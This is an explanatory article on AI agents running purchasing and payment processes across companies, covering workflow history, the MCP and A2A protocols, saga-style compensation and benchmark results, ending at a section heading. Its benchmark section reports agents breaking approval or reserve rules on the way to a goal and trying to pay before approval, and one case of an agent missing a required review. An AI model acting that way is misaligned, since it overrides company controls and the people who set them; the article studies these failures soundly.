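# AI agents that hand work to one another and run whole business processes without people

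## What does it mean for AI agents to run a business process without people?

A business process is a set of coordinated activities that achieve a business goal, such as settling an insurance claim or purchasing a part, from the first request to the payment of the supplier. An AI agent is software built on a language model that observes a situation, decides what to do and acts through tools, which in a company usually means reading and changing records in other software. Researchers and software vendors now propose that agents run business processes from start to finish, passing tasks to one another across the systems of one or more companies, without a person handling any step in between.

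Companies already run a good deal of software that nobody touches, so the phrase "without people" doesn't by itself distinguish AI agents from other automation. For example, a scheduled job that releases a blocked invoice once the goods have arrived involves neither a person nor AI.

### A purchase from request to payment

A pump manufacturer needs 1,000 steel brackets. *Procure-To-Payment (P2P) Object-centric Event Log in OCEL 2.0 Standard* (Park and Tacke, 2023) describes the steps of such a purchase in a simulated dataset that follows the transactions of SAP, a widely used business software package. Someone in production notices the need and enters a purchase requisition, a formal internal request, which a manager approves. A buyer in purchasing sends a request for quotation to several suppliers, records their prices, picks a supplier and creates a purchase order, which also needs approval.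 When the brackets arrive, a warehouse clerk records a goods receipt. The supplier's invoice goes to accounts payable for the three-way match, a check that the order, the goods receipt and the invoice agree, and then the company pays.

Most of these steps leave a record in the company's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. An ERP is a system of record, meaning software that holds a company's authoritative data on a subject, here its orders, stock and accounts. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes it as the single source of truth for a business and notes that it enforces some validation rules but leaves most of the business logic to whoever is using it. The supplier records the same purchase as a sale in its own system of record, and neither firm can normally write into the other's.

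People fill the gaps by carrying information from one place to another. The buyer opens emailed quotations and types the prices into the ERP. The warehouse clerk counts the brackets and enters the number. If the invoice comes on paper, somebody in accounts may key it in. People also do a different kind of work, which is handling exceptions, the cases that the normal process does not cover. If the clerk counts 900 brackets when the order was for 1,000, somebody has to decide whether to accept the part delivery, hold the payment or look for the missing 100 elsewhere.

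*BPI Challenge 2019*, a purchasing log from a multinational paint and coatings company, covers 251,734 order items and almost 1.6 million recorded events. It lists 607 human users and 20 automated ones. Even normal purchases are handled in different ways. Some items need a three-way match of order, goods receipt and invoice, while others need only a match of order and invoice. A rent contract may be a single order item with twelve receipts and twelve invoices, each for a twelfth of the total.

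In *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay*, a consultancy's entry to the contest around this dataset, Porter, Masse and colleagues looked at six frequent activities that were sometimes done by software and sometimes by people. The instances done by people made up 49% of all events in the log. Exceptions were rarer and unevenly spread. At least one recorded value differed from the value on the order in 1.1% of completed items, or roughly 2,200 items in a little over a year, but the share was 53% among purchases of services. The analysts note that some of these mismatches may come from taxes, shipping charges or the way the company disguised its figures.

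In one of their cases, an exception involving a single large supplier, users cancelled a number of invoices more than 120 days after clearing them for payment, then entered new invoices and cleared those within minutes. The analysts suspected a correction of price or quantity but could not check, because the system did not record a reason. The users presumably knew the reason from a phone call or an email, but an agent with access only to the ERP would have known no more than the analysts did.

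People also serve as checks on one another. Porter and colleagues flagged 3,384 completed items, worth €61.4 million, for which the same person had created the order item and recorded receipt of the goods. That combination makes fraud easier because one person can both order something and confirm that it arrived.

### Automation before language models

Software began to take over the routing of such work decades ago. In *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) trace the development from workflow management systems, which tracked each piece of work and kept digital records of it, to systems in which an analyst draws the process as a diagram and an engine moves every case along it. These diagrams are often drawn in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), which would show the bracket purchase as a row of boxes with a branching point after the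 match. One arrow leads to payment if the documents agree, and another leads to a clerk's task list if they don't.

Robotic process automation (RPA) was used to automate the retyping. An RPA bot operates software through its screens, as a person would, so it can copy an amount from an invoice into an ERP form without any change to either program. It follows fixed rules and suits work in which the designer can foresee every situation. Electronic data interchange (EDI) similarly reduced retyping between companies. Two companies agree on a fixed format for orders and invoices, and the buyer's system sends the order straight to the supplier's.

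All of these require someone to write down in advance what should happen. Jennings, Norman and colleagues (2000), in *Autonomous Agents for Business Process Management*, saw this as the central weakness of workflow engines. An engine needs a description of the process and every possible deviation from it, and nobody in a large organisation can supply one, because people fall ill, tasks overrun and circumstances change. Their project, ADEPT, assigned each main activity to an autonomous program, called an agent, that would work out how to do it and negotiate with other agents for the services it needed. They already defined agents as doing most of their work "without the direct intervention of humans or other agents".

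Other researchers were writing a common language for such programs. Finin, Weber and colleagues (1993) drafted one for a research effort of the US defence agency DARPA, in *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language plus example agent policies and architectures*. Some of its message types were plain, such as "ask" and "tell", and others helped agents find each other. *The KQML Language* explains that an agent could "advertise" the messages it was willing to handle, or "recruit" a suitable agent for a particular message. Two open standards now fill much the same role. MCP (Model Context Protocol) gives agents access to tools and data, and A2A (Agent2Agent protocol) lets them pass tasks to each other.

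ADEPT got as far as a prototype. *Implementing a Business Process Management System Using ADEPT* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2000) describes how it was applied to British Telecom's process for quoting a price for a customer's network. The full process had 38 tasks and nine choice points. Of the system's nine agents, six represented British Telecom's own units and three represented outside firms that bid to vet the customer. Designs for chains of agents that cross company boundaries are therefore at least 25 years old.

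People did about half of the tasks in that process. Lawyers judged whether the requested service was legal in the country concerned, surveyors visited the site, and engineers designed the network. Programs priced the standard services and delivered the final quote. The agents could negotiate over who would perform the legal check and on what terms, but a lawyer still had to perform it. Exception handling was similarly limited to the kinds of trouble a designer had thought of. *Agent-Based Business Process Management*, an earlier account of the project by Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, describes an exception handler in every agent that could respond to a late service by rescheduling it, renegotiating the agreement or ending it.

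A language model can at least attempt the lawyer's part, since it can read a contract or a customer's request and form a view. But the surveyor's part, like the warehouse clerk's in the bracket purchase, depends on checking physical things. However good the agents are, the goods receipt will be wrong if the brackets are miscounted.

### Who performs the work and who directs it

Dumas and colleagues offer a way to sort these arrangements. They distinguish performing an activity from orchestration, which means deciding which activity comes next and who or what performs it. Either role can fall to a person, to a rule-based system or to an agent. The result is a triangle of process types. In one corner people both direct and perform everything, as in a criminal investigation. In another, fixed rules do, as with the welding and painting robots in a car plant. Agents do both in the third corner,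 and the illustration there happens to be purchasing: agents study the market, adjust their negotiating strategy to the supplier and have the authority to close the deal. (They draw this on an experimental study of negotiations, so one should not read it as a portrait of a company in operation.)

The orchestrator determines which region of the triangle a process belongs to. Handing over individual activities moves the process within that region. Each activity is classified by its main actor, so an employee who registers an invoice that a machine has prefilled still performs that activity manually.

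The bracket purchase can sit in any of the three regions:

| Region | Who orchestrates | Who performs the activities | What happens when 900 brackets arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | The buyer | The buyer and clerks; an agent summarises the quotations | The buyer calls the supplier and decides |
| Rule-based | A workflow engine: low stock triggers an order to the contracted supplier | Software creates the order, matches the invoice and pays; warehouse staff count the goods | The engine blocks the invoice and puts it on a clerk's list |
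| Agentic | An agent with a goal: 1,000 brackets by a set date, under a set price | Agents invite and compare quotations, order, match and pay; warehouse staff count the goods | An agent accepts the part delivery, asks for a credit note or buys the rest elsewhere |

Mixed cases are probably more common than pure ones. For example, a workflow engine that calls on an agent to read invoices still orchestrates the process by rules, while the agent performs one activity. When several agents share the orchestration, they can follow many patterns, from a fixed pipeline to a group of equals.

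The difference between the rule-based row and the agentic one is the difference between automation and autonomy. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto by 18 researchers including Dumas, defines automation as the execution of predefined tasks or workflows exactly as specified. Autonomy means that an agent perceives, reasons and chooses how to act towards a goal, within limits that the organisation sets (the manifesto calls this framed autonomy). In the manifesto's example, also from purchasing, a buyer agent sends out requests for quotations, evaluates the responses and decides which supplier to contract with. The suppliers have agents too, some AI and some human, because the manifesto also uses "agent" for people.

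Autonomy in this sense has little to do with how many people are involved. The automatic reorder in the rule-based row has no autonomy, though it may run without anyone's involvement. An agent that reports to a buyer still has some autonomy if it chooses which suppliers to research.

*Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026) shows the difference on a small scale. Its agent has one tool to look up how the company's software services work, one to read data and one to write it. A user asks for a purchase order with a valid type code for a certain supplier, followed by the goods receipt. The request doesn't mention order items, which an order needs, and the valid codes are only in a separate list. An agent that has seen only summaries of the services may fill in a plausible but wrong value, such as "NORMAL". With the lookup tool, the agent can find the missing specification and see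 that the goods receipt comes next. An RPA bot wouldn't need to look anything up, because its programmer would have entered the items and the code beforehand, but it couldn't handle the next request unless someone had programmed that too.

### Three claims in one phrase

When a vendor or a researcher describes a process that runs "without human intervention", the words can carry three different claims.

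The most modest meaning is that **nobody acts in the normal case**. The brackets arrive in full, the three documents match and the payment goes out. Fixed rules did this long before language models. In the paint company's log, software took over the recording of one supplier's goods receipts from people in February 2018, and it took over most of another supplier's invoices that August. But Porter and colleagues found that a high rate of automation in one activity did not reliably mean a high rate in the others, even for the same supplier, so an item could pass through several steps automatically and then wait for a clerk.

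The claim that **nobody acts even in exceptions** is much larger. As Dumas and colleagues observe, an automated system that meets a situation with no predefined procedure may have to stop or ask a person. The agent proposals are new in that software would use judgement at that point. A catalogue of agents in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes one for invoice exceptions in general and another for exceptions caused by a missing goods receipt. However, the general agent either handles the exception itself or works with other agents to offer the user some ways to resolve it, so a user is still involved in some cases. The catalogue entries also describe only what the agents are meant to do and give no evidence of how often they get it right.

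An agent can resolve an exception only if it notices it, and a missed exception can go undetected. *TRACE* (2026) works through a case in which an agent processes a consultant's invoice for $45,000. The agent's written procedure treats anything under $50,000 as standard, but nobody has updated it since company policy changed to require a procurement review for invoices over $25,000. The supplier's record is flagged for procurement review, and the purchase order shows procurement approval as pending, but the agent finds that the amounts agree and takes the match as satisfied. A clerk with the same outdated instructions might well have done the same. In the statistics, an invoice that passes because the agent missed an exception looks the same as one that was fine, so a company that measures success by the share of invoices nobody touched will count it as a success.

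The third possible claim is that **nobody supervises**, meaning that no person watches the process with the power to step in. Dumas and colleagues describe autonomous systems as ones in which agents manage the process "without human supervision", but in the next sentence they allow for human supervisors who intervene to prevent undesired consequences. Presumably the first phrase refers to directing each step and the second to overseeing the whole process, but a company buying such a system would want to know which was meant. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) is more explicit, ranking agents on five levels of autonomy, from those that only retrieve and explain information, through those that prepare an action for a person to approve, to those that execute high-impact workflows on their own. Even at the top level, it requires continuous monitoring, strong means of reversing actions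 and escalating problems, and a formal decision by the company to accept the risk. Calvanese and colleagues allow for systems with little or no human intervention, though most of their manifesto concerns how to constrain them.

A company can claim that its agents handle exceptions without people and still have people supervise them. Suppose a delivery of brackets arrives a hundred short, an agent orders the missing ones from a second supplier at three in the morning, and a buyer reads the log at nine. The agent handled the exception without a person. Whether the buyer's review counts as useful supervision depends on whether the second order can still be cancelled at nine and whether the log includes the reason for it.

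## How does one agent hand work to another across company systems?

To order missing brackets at three in the morning, the buyer's agent has to read and write records in its own company's ERP, which it can do through MCP. It also has to get an order to a supplier whose ERP it can't touch, which it can do through A2A. EDI could carry the order too if the two firms had already set up a common format, but it would leave little room for unforeseen questions.

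### Tools and agents

The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* To use it with an ERP, a developer puts a small program called an MCP server in front of the ERP. The server provides a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it expects. "Read stock level" might need a part number, while "create purchase order" might need a supplier, a part, a quantity and a price. According to AgentRank's *A2A vs MCP agent protocol comparison*, agents fetch this list while they run, so nobody has to program the choice of tool in advance. The language model produces only the tool's name and inputs. Ordinary software then makes the call, and the ERP applies whatever checks it has.

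Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it two months later to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, according to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026). Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* repeats an analogy from Google's documentation, in which a car mechanic uses diagnostic equipment through MCP, and a customer talks to the shop manager, or the manager deals with a parts supplier, through A2A. The customer's conversation can take several turns and last for days. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* draws the same distinction in technical terms, between an exchange that keeps its state and a call to a single function.

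MCP and A2A now overlap more than they did. Metavert's *A2A Protocol (Agent-to-Agent Protocol)* reports that the July 2026 version of MCP added an extension for long-running tasks, so a supplier could now offer its order desk as an MCP tool and take two weeks to return the result. The protocols still differ in how much the caller has to know. An agent calling an MCP tool must fill in the tool's inputs correctly, while an agent using A2A can describe what it wants and leave the supplier's agent to work out the steps or ask for anything missing.

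### The parts of an A2A exchange

The protocol's first stable version, 1.0, was finalized on 12 March 2026. In August the project moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to its home for agent software, the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. Ghumare's second instalment, that September, still described version 1.0. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists the version's main additions: several interchangeable technical formats for the same operations, a way for two agents to agree on a protocol version, support for several customers behind one address, and signed Agent Cards.

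An Agent Card is a file that a company publishes at a standard location on its web domain. It gives the agent's name, the addresses where other software can reach it, the ways to log in and a list of skills. Each skill has an identifier, a description and some tags, and may include sample requests. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data objects, calls skills "largely a descriptive concept". The company writes the descriptions itself, and a signature on the card can show that nobody has altered them, but not that they are accurate.

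Once the buyer's agent has the card, it sends a message. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a message as one turn of communication, made of parts that hold text, a file, a link or structured data. The supplier's agent may answer a simple question with a single message. For anything longer, it creates a task, a unit of work with an identifier and a state.

A new task is normally *submitted* and then *working*. It can be interrupted by *input required*, which means the supplier's agent needs more information, or *authorisation required*, which means the agent needs a credential or an approval. The task ends as *completed*, *failed*, *canceled* or *rejected*. A ninth value, *unspecified*, covers an unknown state. A supplier's agent can reject a task at the outset or later, once it determines that it can't or won't continue. After a task ends, it accepts no further messages.

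The result of a task is an artifact, such as an order confirmation. Artifacts are made of the same kinds of parts as messages. Under the specification, developers should deliver results as artifacts and should not rely on messages for critical information, because the supplier's agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history and a buyer that loses its connection may miss some.

The buyer's agent can follow a long task in three ways. It can poll, asking for the task's status at intervals. It can hold a connection open and receive updates as they occur. Or it can register a webhook, which is a web address where it receives a notice from the supplier's system whenever the task changes. Webhooks suit a purchase that takes weeks because neither side has to keep a connection open.

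### An order for 1,000 brackets

In the invented exchange below, the pump manufacturer orders another 1,000 brackets from a supplier that wants payment in advance. Except for the payment, each step between the two companies uses an operation that A2A defines.

| Time | What happens | Task state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May, 03:02 | The buyer's agent fetches the supplier's Agent Card and finds a skill named "process purchase order". | No task yet |
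| 03:03 | It sends order PO-4711 as structured data: 1,000 steel brackets, part number B-20, €2.40 each, delivery by 22 May. It includes a webhook address. | Submitted; the supplier's server issues the identifier task-88 |
| 03:04 | The supplier's agent starts on the order. | Working |
| 03:06 | The supplier's agent asks which coating the buyer wants, zinc or paint. | Input required |
| 03:07 | The buyer's agent looks up the technical drawing through MCP and replies "zinc", with the identifier task-88. | Working |
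| 03:10 | The supplier's agent adds an artifact: an order confirmation and an invoice for €2,400. | Working |
| 5 May | The buyer's company pays by bank transfer. | Working |
| 20 May | The supplier ships the brackets, and its agent adds a dispatch note. The supplier's system posts a notice to the webhook. | Completed |

Of everything in this exchange, fixed-format EDI would have handled the question about the coating worst. If the drawing had not answered it, the buyer's agent could have left the task paused until an engineer came to work and replied. The supplier's agent would have received the same kind of message either way. A2A therefore works equally well for chains that include people, so its use doesn't show that a process runs without them.

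The buyer's agent receives only a card, a task identifier, some states and two artifacts from the supplier. The supplier doesn't have to reveal which model its agent uses, how the agent reasoned, what it remembers from other customers or which tools it called. Companies have good commercial reasons to want this privacy, since a supplier wouldn't show a customer its stock levels or margin. But it makes the chain harder to oversee, because the buyer can't tell whether "working" means that a machine is stamping brackets or that an agent is stuck in a loop.

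The company that placed the first order sees less of the work with each further handoff. The supplier might use A2A to order plating for the brackets from another company. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, documents that each of its brokers (agents that pass requests on to other agents) issues its own identifiers to its caller and keeps a private table linking them to the next broker's identifiers. The pump manufacturer would therefore know task-88 but not the number of the plating job. If the plating failed, it would learn only what the supplier's agent passed on.

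### What a chain needs besides messages

A purchasing chain has to start without a person typing a request, for example when the stock of brackets falls below the reorder level, a supplier's invoice arrives, or a delivery hasn't come by 22 May. A2A begins with a client's first request and doesn't monitor stock or dates, so the buyer's company needs other software to turn changes in the ERP into events, run timers and start the agent.

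**Both companies have to store the task's details during the wait.** The buyer's agent has nothing to do between 4 May and 20 May, so it makes no sense to keep a language model running for those sixteen days. When the notice arrives, ordinary software has to look up what task-88 was about and give the agent the order, the confirmation and the proof of payment. Ghumare points out that the protocol's ready-made Python code keeps tasks in the computer's working memory by default, and a restart erases them. Developers can switch to a database, and they need to do the same for the webhook registrations. Otherwise, a restart on 12 May could leave the supplier's server with no record of where to send the notice. The buyer should also keep its own copy of everything important, because A2A allows the supplier's server to delete finished tasks.

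Shorter waits also cause trouble. By default, a request that creates a task doesn't return until the task ends or needs input, and Ghumare suspects this default whenever an agent's calls time out. In another passage of the A2A specification, the same request returns immediately, so a careful developer sets the option explicitly.

**The results need a structure that software can check.** To process an order confirmation, the buyer's ERP needs the quantity, price and date in separate fields rather than in a paragraph of prose. A2A lets agents send structured data and lets both sides list the file types they can handle. The usual type for structured data is JSON, which is text with named fields, but choosing JSON doesn't determine which fields an order confirmation must have. The two companies have to agree on those separately. They could reuse an EDI format, or the supplier could declare an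 extension in its Agent Card and require its customers to support it.

**The fields also have to mean the same thing to both companies.** A quantity of 10 may be ten brackets or ten boxes of a hundred. A delivery date may be the day the goods leave the supplier or the day they reach the customer, and a price may or may not include tax. A language model will often guess the right meaning from context, but a wrong guess can go unnoticed. Software that checks an order's structure will accept ten boxes when the buyer wanted ten brackets. A2A's supporters acknowledge this gap. In the press release for the protocol's first anniversary, Luca Muscariello of Cisco called A2A "the syntactic layer" and described richer semantics as work still to be done. Ghumare finds the same gap in Agent Cards. The skills they list have no agreed meanings, so a company has to match jobs to agents with a language model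 or a table it maintains itself. There is also no standard registry of agents, so the buyer's agent must already know the supplier's web domain or find it in a catalogue.

**The chain must not do the same thing twice.** Suppose the connection drops at 03:03, after the buyer's agent sends the order but before the reply arrives. The agent has no confirmation that the supplier received the order. The company may get 2,000 brackets if the agent sends it again, or none if it doesn't.

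The usual remedy is to make the operation idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. A2A makes this optional for new messages. The supplier's agent may use each message's identifier to recognise duplicates, but it doesn't have to. The buyer can't choose the task's identifier, because only the supplier's server can issue one, but the buyer can ask for a list of its recent tasks before trying again. Ghumare counts this operation among the more important additions in version 1.0.

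A language model makes the problem slightly worse. A conventional program resends an exact copy when it retries, but an agent that restarts from the beginning may rewrite the order with different wording and a new message identifier, so a check for duplicate messages would miss it. It is safer for ordinary software to assign and store the order number PO-4711 before the agent sends anything, and for the supplier's ERP to reject a second order with the same number from the same customer.

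The supplier's system must try at least once to deliver each notice to the webhook, but it may deliver the same one twice, and it may give up after several failures. If a notice about an invoice triggers a payment, the buyer's software has to record that the invoice has been paid so that it doesn't pay again when a duplicate arrives. It also has to poll now and then in case a notice never arrives.

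### When the supplier cancels a prepaid order

On 14 May the supplier's stamping machine breaks, and the supplier cancels the order. The pump manufacturer has already paid €2,400.

A single database could handle this easily by treating the changes as one transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. Databases normally do this by locking the records involved until the transaction ends. But no database covers both companies and the bank, and nobody can lock records for weeks.

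Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed an alternative for transactions that last a long time. The designer splits the long transaction into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes, and writes a compensating step C₁, C₂, … for every step except the last. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps run, T₁ to Tₙ, or the process stops after some step Tⱼ and the compensations run in reverse order:

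T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A compensating step cancels the original step, but it doesn't necessarily restore everything to its earlier state. Cancelling a flight reservation, for example, frees a seat but doesn't bring back a passenger whom the airline turned away while the plane was full.

Here is the bracket order as a saga:

| Step | Compensation | Who can carry out the compensation |
|---|---|---|
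| T₁: reserve €2,400 in the budget | C₁: release the reservation | The buyer |
| T₂: place the order | C₂: cancel the order and close it in both ERPs | Buyer and supplier, each in its own system |
| T₃: pay €2,400 | C₃: get the money back | The supplier |
| T₄: receive the brackets | None; this is the step that fails | |

The saga's guarantee holds only if every compensation can eventually succeed. Here C₃ depends on another company, the supplier, and the buyer's agent can only ask it for a refund. The supplier may refund the money in a month, offer a credit note instead, keep part of the sum for steel it has already cut, or go bankrupt.

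How the supplier's agent asks depends on a choice its developers made earlier. In the exchange above, task-88 stays open until the goods leave the factory, so on 14 May the supplier's agent can set it to *failed* or *rejected*, and the buyer's webhook receives a notice. Many developers would find it more natural to mark the task complete as soon as the order is confirmed, at 03:10 on 4 May. The task would then have ended ten days before the machine broke, and the supplier's agent couldn't use it to report anything. The agent would have to contact the buyer as a new client, and if the buyer doesn't publish an Agent Card and accept incoming tasks, someone would have to send an email instead.

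The buyer's agent can't reopen the order in either case. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains that a task can't restart once it has ended, which gives both sides a stable record of what they asked for and what they got. A refund request is therefore a new task. It can carry the order's context identifier and a reference to task-88, so the supplier's agent can see what the request is about. Even if the new task ends as *completed*, the money may not have arrived. Payment takes place outside A2A, and only a bank statement or a separate payment protocol can confirm it.

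A2A's cancel operation is of limited use here. A client can use it to ask the server to cancel a running task, but the attempt may fail, and it does not affect any payment. If the buyer had tried to cancel on 19 May, when the brackets were already on the loading dock, the supplier's agent could have reported that the task could no longer be canceled.

Each step of a saga takes effect at once, so other parts of the business will have acted on the order in the meantime. The production planner could see from 4 May that 1,000 brackets were on the way and may have promised pumps to a customer. No compensation in the table deals with that promise. An agent might reasonably buy the brackets from a second supplier instead of unwinding everything, but the company would then be without €4,800 until the refund comes. Whether the agent may do this depends on whether its spending limit applies to each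 order or to the total outstanding, which didn't matter before the cancellation.

Ordinary purchasing avoids most of these difficulties because payment, the hardest step to reverse, comes last, after the goods receipt and the three-way match. A company that lets agents place orders could keep that sequence wherever suppliers accept it and refer prepayments to a person.

### Who sets the route

A person or system has to record that T₁ to T₃ have taken effect and start the compensations. The workflow engine is one candidate. In BPMN, a designer can attach a compensating activity to any step, add a timer and draw a branch for a cancelled order. The engine stores the position of every case, so a wait of sixteen days is no harder for it to handle than a short one.

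Agents can work inside such a diagram. Datalite's *A2A Agent Task*, documentation for a commercial process engine, describes three kinds of agent step. The first runs a single operation with a local language model, such as reading an invoice. The second lets a local model use tools several times in a limited loop before it returns a result. The third hands the work to a remote agent over A2A. The process calls a company-approved remote skill by its fixed ID, and the engine validates the artifact that comes back. The designer has already decided which agent gets the job and what happens next, so the remote agent chooses only how to do the work.

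The alternative is to let an agent choose the flow. Given the goal of getting 1,000 brackets by a certain date, it decides whether to chase the refund first, look for another supplier or ask production to wait. It can respond to a cancellation in ways that no diagram contains, such as accepting 400 finished brackets and a refund for the rest. Jennings and colleagues claimed the same advantage for ADEPT's agents.

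But an agent with this freedom still needs durable state, timers and protection against duplicates. A language model doesn't provide these, so the company must build them around the agent or give them to it as tools. The agent could also get a compensation wrong in ways that an engine following a correct diagram would not. For instance, it might release the budget reservation as soon as the supplier agrees to a refund, and leave the company short of money if the refund never arrives.

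So the choice depends on which failures a company expects. If most of its exceptions are of known types, a diagram with agents in a few of the boxes lets it test compensations beforehand. If the exceptions are varied and the sums are small, letting an agent choose its own steps may save more than it loses. A company can also combine the two by fixing the steps for approval and payment and letting the agent choose suppliers and settle details. Calvanese and colleagues' framed autonomy would allow this. Datalite's documentation shows that an engine can include remote agents, but it gives no results from running processes to show which arrangement fails less often.

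Companies can also turn existing applications into agents. Suppose the pump manufacturer has a twenty-year-old stock program that only the warehouse staff know how to use. A developer could put an agent in front of it, publish an Agent Card with a skill such as "answer stock questions", and let other agents send questions in plain language. The new agent would translate each request into the program's commands, so the program itself wouldn't have to change.

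Wrapping a system in an agent is attractive when requests vary or need clarification. For a simple lookup, an MCP tool would be the better choice, because a plain function can do the job exactly, without the cost and occasional mistakes of a language model. A wrapper also inherits the weaknesses of the system behind it. For example, if an agent that wraps an ERP replaces a user who knew that brackets for the export model need a different coating, somebody has to write that down for the agent.

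### How many companies use A2A

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (9 April 2026) reported that support for the protocol had grown in its first year from more than 50 organisations to more than 150. It also reported that Microsoft and AWS had built A2A into their agent platforms, and that companies were using it in production in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations. The supporters include SAP, so a manufacturer that runs SAP's software has some reason to expect A2A to reach its purchasing department.

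The count of supporters is weak evidence of use. Dubach dates the figure of 150 to July 2025, three months after the launch, and the Agentic AI Foundation still gave "over 150" in August 2026, so the published number has hardly moved in a year. Most of the supporters named in the April announcement sell software or cloud services, and they can support a protocol by adding it to a product whether or not their customers switch it on. IntuitionLabs' *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) similarly argues that the membership and project activity of the foundation as a whole show industry interest but do not establish that agents from different vendors work together reliably in production.

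The claim of production use would be stronger if the Linux Foundation's announcement named a company that runs such a system, but it lists only industries. The announcement also came four weeks after version 1.0 froze, so the deployments behind it were presumably built on earlier versions. The version matters because the protocol is meant to let strangers connect, and software written for version 0.3 can't communicate with an agent that offers only 1.0. The official JavaScript code for 1.0 wasn't generally available until 22 July.

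The foundation's August announcement gives more specific examples. Huawei uses A2A between the assistant on its phones and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is connecting to it so that people can start messages and calls through the assistant. These hand-offs do pass between two companies' software, but they are short, begin with a request from the phone's owner and involve no goods or invoices, so they test little of what the bracket order needs.

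AgentRank, which indexes public code, counted about 2,400 repositories related to A2A in March 2026 and 25,632 related to MCP. Some difference is expected, because one agent may use dozens of tools and never contact an agent at another firm. Repositories are also a poor measure of business use. A better measure would be the number of tasks that agents at one company complete for agents at another, and the share that end as *failed* or need a person's help. Neither announcement includes these figures.

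## How reliably can one agent carry out a business process within its rules?

Until companies publish such figures, the most detailed evidence comes from benchmarks. Researchers build a small imitation of a company's software, give an agent a job in it and check the result. Most benchmarks test a single agent, so they don't measure errors that pass between agents, but a company would want to know how one agent performs before connecting several.

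TheAgentCompany (2024), a simulated software firm, and CRMArena-Pro (2025), a simulated Salesforce system, are now mostly of historical interest. Three benchmarks from October 2026 test current models and check more closely what the agents did to the records.

### How a stateful benchmark works

In a stateful benchmark, the agent's changes to records last for the rest of the run. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a stateful benchmark from Microsoft. Each task has the starting contents of a database, the customer's goal, a set of tools, instructions for a simulated user and a hidden list of checks.

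A task about the bracket purchase might start with an order for 1,000 brackets, a goods receipt for 900 and an unpaid invoice. The agent has to settle the invoice. A second language model plays the buyer, who knows that the other 100 brackets are on their way but mentions it only if the agent asks. The checks test whether the agent paid for 900 brackets, left the order open for the remaining 100 and changed nothing else.

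Before each attempt, the software resets the database so that no attempt can affect the next. The agent talks to the simulated user and calls tools until the conversation ends. Each check then returns 1 or 0, and the software multiplies the results:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

If any part of the score is zero, the whole attempt fails. The agent can take any steps that produce the right records, and a polite closing message earns no credit by itself. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the database, so a company that only watched for error messages would have missed them.

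The final records don't always show whether the agent followed the rules. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) notes that the same final action can comply with policy in one case and violate it in another, depending on earlier approvals and records. A €2,400 payment looks the same on a bank statement whether the manager approved it beforehand or found out about it afterwards.

### Goals, process and protection

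*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the steps an agent takes in each run as well as the final result. Its 50 tasks involve payments, currency exchange and managing company funds. The agent starts with nine tools, which it uses to find and call 601 others. It also has access to 789 documents, some of which are out of date or apply to a different product or region.

A run counts as a strict success only if it passes three groups of checks:

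Success = G ∧ P ∧ F

G covers the goal, such as a supplier receiving the right amount. P covers the process, such as getting approval before a transfer. F covers protection, meaning the agent leaves certain records alone and causes no prohibited side effects. The symbol ∧ means "and", so an agent that reaches the goal but breaks a rule on the way still fails.

In one task, a customer has $60 in an account and must keep at least $20 there throughout. The customer owes an accountant $60 now and another $40 two simulated minutes later. An agent paid the $60 at once, which emptied the account. Then a refund of $18.66 arrived, the agent posted an adjustment of $50, and it paid the remaining $40. The accountant was paid in full and the account ended with $28.66, above the minimum, but the first payment had broken the reserve requirement. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went below a required reserve and later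 restored it in four of its 150 runs.

| Model | Runs per task | Goal | Process | Protection | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 64.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 64.7% | 94.7% | 100.0% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 46.7% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 | 42.0% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | 0.0% | 18.7% | 89.3% | 0.0% |

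Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-6 Sol is weak evidence that it performs better. Claude Opus 5 was run only once on each of the 50 tasks, and the usual margin of error for a sample of that size is about 13 points either way.

In most of their failed runs, the two leading models did not finish the job. Claude Opus 5 broke a process or protection rule in only two runs, and it missed the goal in both. GPT-6 Sol reached the goal but broke a rule in five of 150 runs. Such hidden violations were more common in a weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, which had 14. In eight of those 14 runs, the agent tried to act before it had approval and the software refused. These attempts count as failures, although no money moved. A company whose own systems enforce approvals would therefore lose less from this kind of mistake than the scores suggest.

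Nine of the ten researchers work at Ant International, a payments company, and the tasks follow procedures from an unnamed payments company. The researchers tested only other firms' models, so they had no model of their own to favor in the results. But they rewrote confidential details of the procedures, and outsiders can't compare the tasks with the originals.

### When the reply is right and the records are wrong

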